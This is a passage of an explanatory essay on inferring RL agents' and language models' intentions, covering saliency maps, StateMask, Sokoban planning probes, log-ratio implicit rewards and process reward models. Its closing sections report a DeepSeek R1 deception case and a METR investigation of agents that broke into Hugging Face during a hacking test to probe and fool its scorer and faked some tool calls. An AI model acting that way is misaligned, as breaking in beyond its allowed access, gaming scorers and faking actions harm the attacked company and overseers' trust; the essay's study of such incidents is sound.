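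In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers fixed the score, reset it, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down. The agent did worse, to differing degrees, but the maps hardly changed. The correlations between change in saliency and change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they didn't show which changes to it would disrupt play.

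The third story was that the agent watched for nearby enemies so it could avoid them. Moving enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on how brightly they appeared in the maps. The agent may still have been avoiding enemies, but the maps were not evidence of it.

These experiments tested three older kinds of saliency map, including Iyer and colleagues', but not SARFA. They used agents trained with A2C, which have no action values. They don't refute SARFA's chess results, where removing a piece gives another legal position and so comes closer to changing the game than blurring a patch of screen does. But they show how easily people can accept a plausible purpose without testing it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations and experiments to check them.

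### Finding the decisive moments

The same question arises for methods, such as HIGHLIGHTS, that use values to pick out the important moments in a run. Researchers can test the selection by making the agent act at random at those moments. If the moments were decisive, the final reward should change a lot. This tests the explanation's *fidelity*, meaning how well it matches what affected the result.

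In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a separate statistical model to predict a game's final result from the record of play, rather than using the agent's values. The explanation consists of the moments that contribute most to the prediction. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a Pong example where the method marks the time steps that mattered most for the agent's defeat.

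Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *StateMask* that EDGE's model is too limited for long games and introduces its own errors, and that an agent's value function doesn't always reflect how important a state is to the final reward. They train a second network, the mask, which either keeps the agent's action at each step or replaces it with a random one. The mask is trained to randomize as many steps as possible while keeping the agent's expected total reward close to the original. The steps it leaves alone are the important ones. In Pong, for example, it can randomize the agent's moves while the ball travels toward the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

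Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten tasks, from Pong to the strategy game StarCraft II, and report that its fidelity was significantly higher than that of existing methods. *RICE* (2024) reports fidelity similar to StateMask's with a design that trains much faster, and uses the important moments to improve agents whose training has stalled.

Values may do poorly here because a value gap measures the effect of only a single departure from the agent's policy. Suppose we replace the robot's left turn with one of its other two actions, chosen at random. Doing this once lowers its expected reward from 9 to 6.75, the average of 8.1 and 5.4. If we do it every time the robot is at the fork, its expected reward V satisfies V = (0.9V + 5.4) / 2, which gives 4.91. The loss rises from 2.25 to 4.09 because a robot that waits returns to the fork and faces another random choice. The difference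 matters most in an agent that acts many times a second, since its value gaps can be tiny. A mask can still reveal the decisive moments because it randomizes many steps together.

StateMask also has an advantage in this comparison, since the test measures almost exactly what the mask learns to do. However, its objective compares only total rewards, so if the agent plays badly, random moves that help at one moment could cancel out random moves that hurt at another.

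The mask needs only the agent's observations and actions, so it works for an actor-critic agent whose critic nobody can inspect. But the moments it finds, like large value gaps, show only that a decision mattered, not what the agent was trying to do.

### Plans inside a network

An observer can look inside the network for a representation of what the agent is about to do, instead of relying on values. Bush and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game.

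The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predict from which direction the agent will next step onto the square and in which direction the agent will push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's route and where the boxes will go. The network builds and revises this plan as it computes, in a way that resembles a search working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

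A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The network might not use it, just as a trained actor doesn't use its critic. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the activity to represent a different route, and found that this could steer the agent onto that route. So the plan, unlike the critic's values, affects what the trained agent does. It also contains more information than a value, since a critic might rate a position at 9, whereas the plan shows which box goes where.

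This is strong evidence that an agent can plan even after model-free training, which bears on whether such agents can intend anything. It doesn't show which parts of the plan the agent intends, because the plan covers every square the agent will cross on its way to a box. The evidence also comes from a game with a small, regular board, where the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would look like.

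*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) later traced how a Sokoban network of this kind builds its plans. It found activity that represents moving in a particular direction from a particular square, and other parts of the network that extend these moves into longer paths. The strength of the activity works somewhat like an action value, since it helps determine which of several competing paths the network keeps. So a network can contain something like values that do drive its choices, but an observer who reads only the critic's output would not find them.

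## Language models, which choose without explicit action values

A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. An agent built on a language model acts by writing commands, for example to run a program or send an email. It never looks up an action value.

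### Training with and without a critic

Developers often finish a model's training with reinforcement learning. Some use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the model. As with other actor-critic agents, the finished model answers without its critic. Even during training, some methods use the critic only to subtract its estimate from an answer's final score, according to *Trust the Critic More* (2026).

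Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the correct ones get an advantage of 0.75 before the division and the wrong ones get −0.25. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how every token in an answer receives the same advantage. A pointless remark in a correct answer therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that this formula fits the definition of an advantage only if the whole answer counts as a single action. Even a complete record of the numbers from training would not include a value for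 any particular token.

Some methods do give language models action values. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns action values and uses them to guide a model's choices. *Q-SFT* trains a model so that its token probabilities translate directly into action values. But *ShiQ* reports that simply applying Q-learning to a language model's *logits*, the raw scores behind its probabilities, is ineffective.

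### Recovering an advantage from two models

For other models, an observer may be able to calculate a substitute from the way training changed the model's probabilities. Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for drifting away from a *reference model*, typically the same model before this stage of training. For each token the penalty is

λ log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. (Many papers write λ as β, but it works like the inverse of the β in softmax choice.)

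Let Q(s, a) be the value of writing token a, including all later penalties but not the one for a itself. In each state, the best policy maximizes

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − λ log (π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))]

At the maximum, the bracket has the same value for every token. If it were higher for one token than for another, shifting a little probability to that token would raise the total. The average of the brackets is the state value V(s), so each bracket must equal V(s). Rearranging gives

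λ log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right side is the advantage. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for language models token by token.

Suppose a language model steers the robot by writing "left" or "right" at the fork, each run scores between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.1:

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Implied advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
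| "left" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14 |
| "right" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 × ln (2/3) = −0.04 |

Going left is worth 0.18 more than going right, yet the trained model still writes "right" more often. The reference model strongly favored "right", and the penalty makes it costly to move away from that. The log-odds formula for softmax choice therefore needs an extra term:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / λ + log [π_ref(a|s) / π_ref(b|s)]

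An observer who looked only at the trained model and left out this term would conclude that going right was worth 0.04 more.

The state value here includes the expected penalty for the current choice, so these advantages average 0.03 instead of zero over the trained model's choices. This doesn't affect the value gap between two tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues assume that the next state is just the old text plus the new token. An agent that uses tools also receives text it can't predict, such as search results. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the log-ratio still gives the advantage in this case. But the log-ratio no longer recovers the reward. The scaled log-ratios over a whole answer add up to its total reward minus the value of the starting state when there is no randomness. Otherwise, the total reward also depends on luck, which the log-ratios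 leave out.

Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model's logits are optimal action values for *some* reward function, so being able to read a model this way is not evidence of its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly found that any reward function can be made to fit any behavior. The calculation is informative only if developers trained the model on a particular reward, with the penalty the observer assumes.

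### When the assumptions fail

The observer has to assume that training reached the optimum, that the reference model is the right one, and that the penalty weight is correct. Each mistake changes the figure for "left":

| Mistake | Observer's estimate | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped when "left" had reached only 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| The observer uses another reference, which gives "left" 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
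| The penalty weight was really 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Using the wrong weight does the least harm, because it multiplies every estimate by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Using the wrong reference can reverse an estimate's sign. For example, if the wrong reference gave "left" a probability of 0.5, the observer would think that training had discouraged going left.

Outsiders often can't find the right reference. Oh and colleagues use public pairs such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version because, they note, most developers don't release intermediate versions of their models. The two models in such a pair can differ by other stages of training besides reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues advise choosing a reference that is neither too far from the trained model nor too close to it. This may produce a useful score, but the derivation holds only for the reference used in the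 penalty.

Some popular training methods have no such penalty and instead *clip* each update. Clipping discourages large changes in a token's probability relative to the version of the model that wrote the latest batch of answers. Changes can still compound across batches, and eight increases of 20% each would more than quadruple a probability. Oh and colleagues argue that their result covers these methods too, because a model can't drift far from the original reference if every probability stays within a small fraction of its original value. Clipping doesn't guarantee that, and even a firm limit on drift wouldn't make the log-ratio proportional to the advantage.

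### Implicit rewards and their critics

Researchers often call the scaled log-ratio an *implicit reward*. It became popular with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a DPO model's implicit rewards could identify individual mistakes. In an accurate summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, they changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token scores identified both false statements and changed little elsewhere, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. The researchers present this as qualitative evidence and call for larger studies.

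They also searched for the summaries that the trained model found most likely, which in their theory amounts to searching for the highest reward. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the model's win rate in comparisons by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and worse, so the implied value became a poorer guide to quality as the search widened.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from an extra output layer on the same network. They trained both kinds on the same data, using six language models. The implicit rewards were worse at ranking paraphrased or translated answers, but as good or better when the subject changed to math or code. They explain that implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may not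 change the reward of another with the same meaning, or may even lower it. In the robot's case, "left" and "take the left corridor" would have the same effect but could have quite different implied advantages.

In another experiment, they trained a model to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit rewards ranked a correct route above an incorrect one in 99.3% of test cases, but the model couldn't write a single correct route. This is possible because the log-ratio measures relative change. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to a hundred in a trillion, the implied advantage at λ = 0.1 is 0.46, over three times the figure for "left", even though the model will still practically never give that answer.

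Implicit rewards have also done poorly at finding errors in step-by-step reasoning. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that an earlier implicit reward model averaged 23.8 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of this ability, and 25.4 when the researchers scored each step separately.

Rafailov and colleagues offer a partial defense of log-ratios. They prove that log-ratios can represent any reward function that fits the standard model of preferences, so the weakness must come from what training teaches the model. Oh and colleagues offer a more practical defense. They used log-ratios to choose the best of eight attempts at a task, to predict whether an attempt would fail, and to find the step where a group of agents went wrong. Across five benchmarks and four families of models, they report better results than trained reward models, and at finding the wrong step they came close to a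 method trained for that purpose. However, for each task they picked whichever way of combining token scores, such as adding or averaging, worked best. Their tests also measure success and failure, not intentions, and a step can ruin a task whatever the agent was trying to do.

### Scoring a step by another model's prospects

A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that the score should be how much the step changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. They estimate this by having a model called the *prover* complete the solution many times from different points. They then train a network, a *process advantage verifier*, to predict the change each step makes, which is the step's advantage under the prover's policy.

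They deliberately choose a prover that differs from the model they want to improve. Ordinary reinforcement learning already uses the model's own advantages, so adding them again would change nothing. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds whether or not the step was any good. Suppose a step raises the model's own chance of solving a problem from 10% to 20%. A prover that makes K attempts, and always recognizes a correct one, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success in one attempt:

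| Prover | Before the step | After the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 10% | 20% | +0.10 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 34% | 59% | +0.25 |
| Best of 64 attempts | 99.9% | almost 100% | +0.001 |

The step and the model's intention in writing it are the same in every row. The score measures the prover's chance of success.

Setlur and colleagues tested their verifiers on math problems with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Searching with a verifier was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished answers with a model that scores only outcomes, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Using the verifiers' scores as an extra reward in training raised accuracy by more than 6% and required only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. These results support using the scores to find correct answers, but Setlur and colleagues note that a model may have to write repetitive or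 even incorrect steps on the way to a correct answer, so a high score doesn't mean that the step is right.

Later methods use other prospects. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses the best of four attempts by the reference model as its prover. *TRACE* (2026) scores each use of a tool by how much it shrinks the distance between zero and a reference model's average log-probability of the correct answer. If the log-probability rises from −4 to −2, the distance halves and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The agent doesn't know the correct answer, so a lucky search can score as high as a well-planned one. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) has a general-purpose model judge each step instead of using prospects.

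The meaning of a log-ratio depends on how the developers trained the model. In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, it compares what will happen if the optimally trained model writes the rest of the answer. *TokenRatio* (2026) uses a training objective that evaluates each token as if the reference model were going to write the rest. The log-ratio then reflects the reference model's action values, even though the trained model will write the rest.

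### How investigators judge motive

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used log-ratios or step scores to establish what a language model intended, though one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a large literature. *VRPO* (2025) plots a critic's token advantages to show which parts of an answer training reinforces, rather than to infer what the model intended. *IR³* (2026) comes closer, using inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective that a model learned and to look for signs that the model exploits flaws in its reward. It builds a separate reward network because DPO's implicit reward is tied to the model's own probabilities and is hard to break down into parts.

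Other investigators change the situation and watch what the model does. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes this as by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's motive. It explains one deception by DeepSeek R1 as an attempt to stay consistent with earlier behavior that the researchers had made up. It also warns that it can be hard to know what a change to the prompt changes. The same difficulty arose when a user told GPT-4 they already knew how to make C-4.

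In the most prominent recent case, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its findings on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine researchers. None of its main sources was a record of action values or log-ratios.

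Part of the evidence resembles the guarantee test. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the "flag" that each task required as proof of success, so getting flags can't have been the reason for the later attack. They kept looking for ways to fool the scorer because they believed it would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so an observer with the correct action values would have found the attack pointless. The agents' written reasoning showed what they thought they had to gain.

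METR couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so it couldn't change the situation and see whether they would still attack. The transcripts were also so long that METR left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. These agents made mistakes, and METR found that they often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The attacking agents had also faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the faked calls METR found were small tests.

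This investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries into serious incidents to cover this too. Log-ratios could help because they measure how training changed a model's choices, but investigators would need access to the trained model and the right reference, and they would need to know what penalty the developers used.
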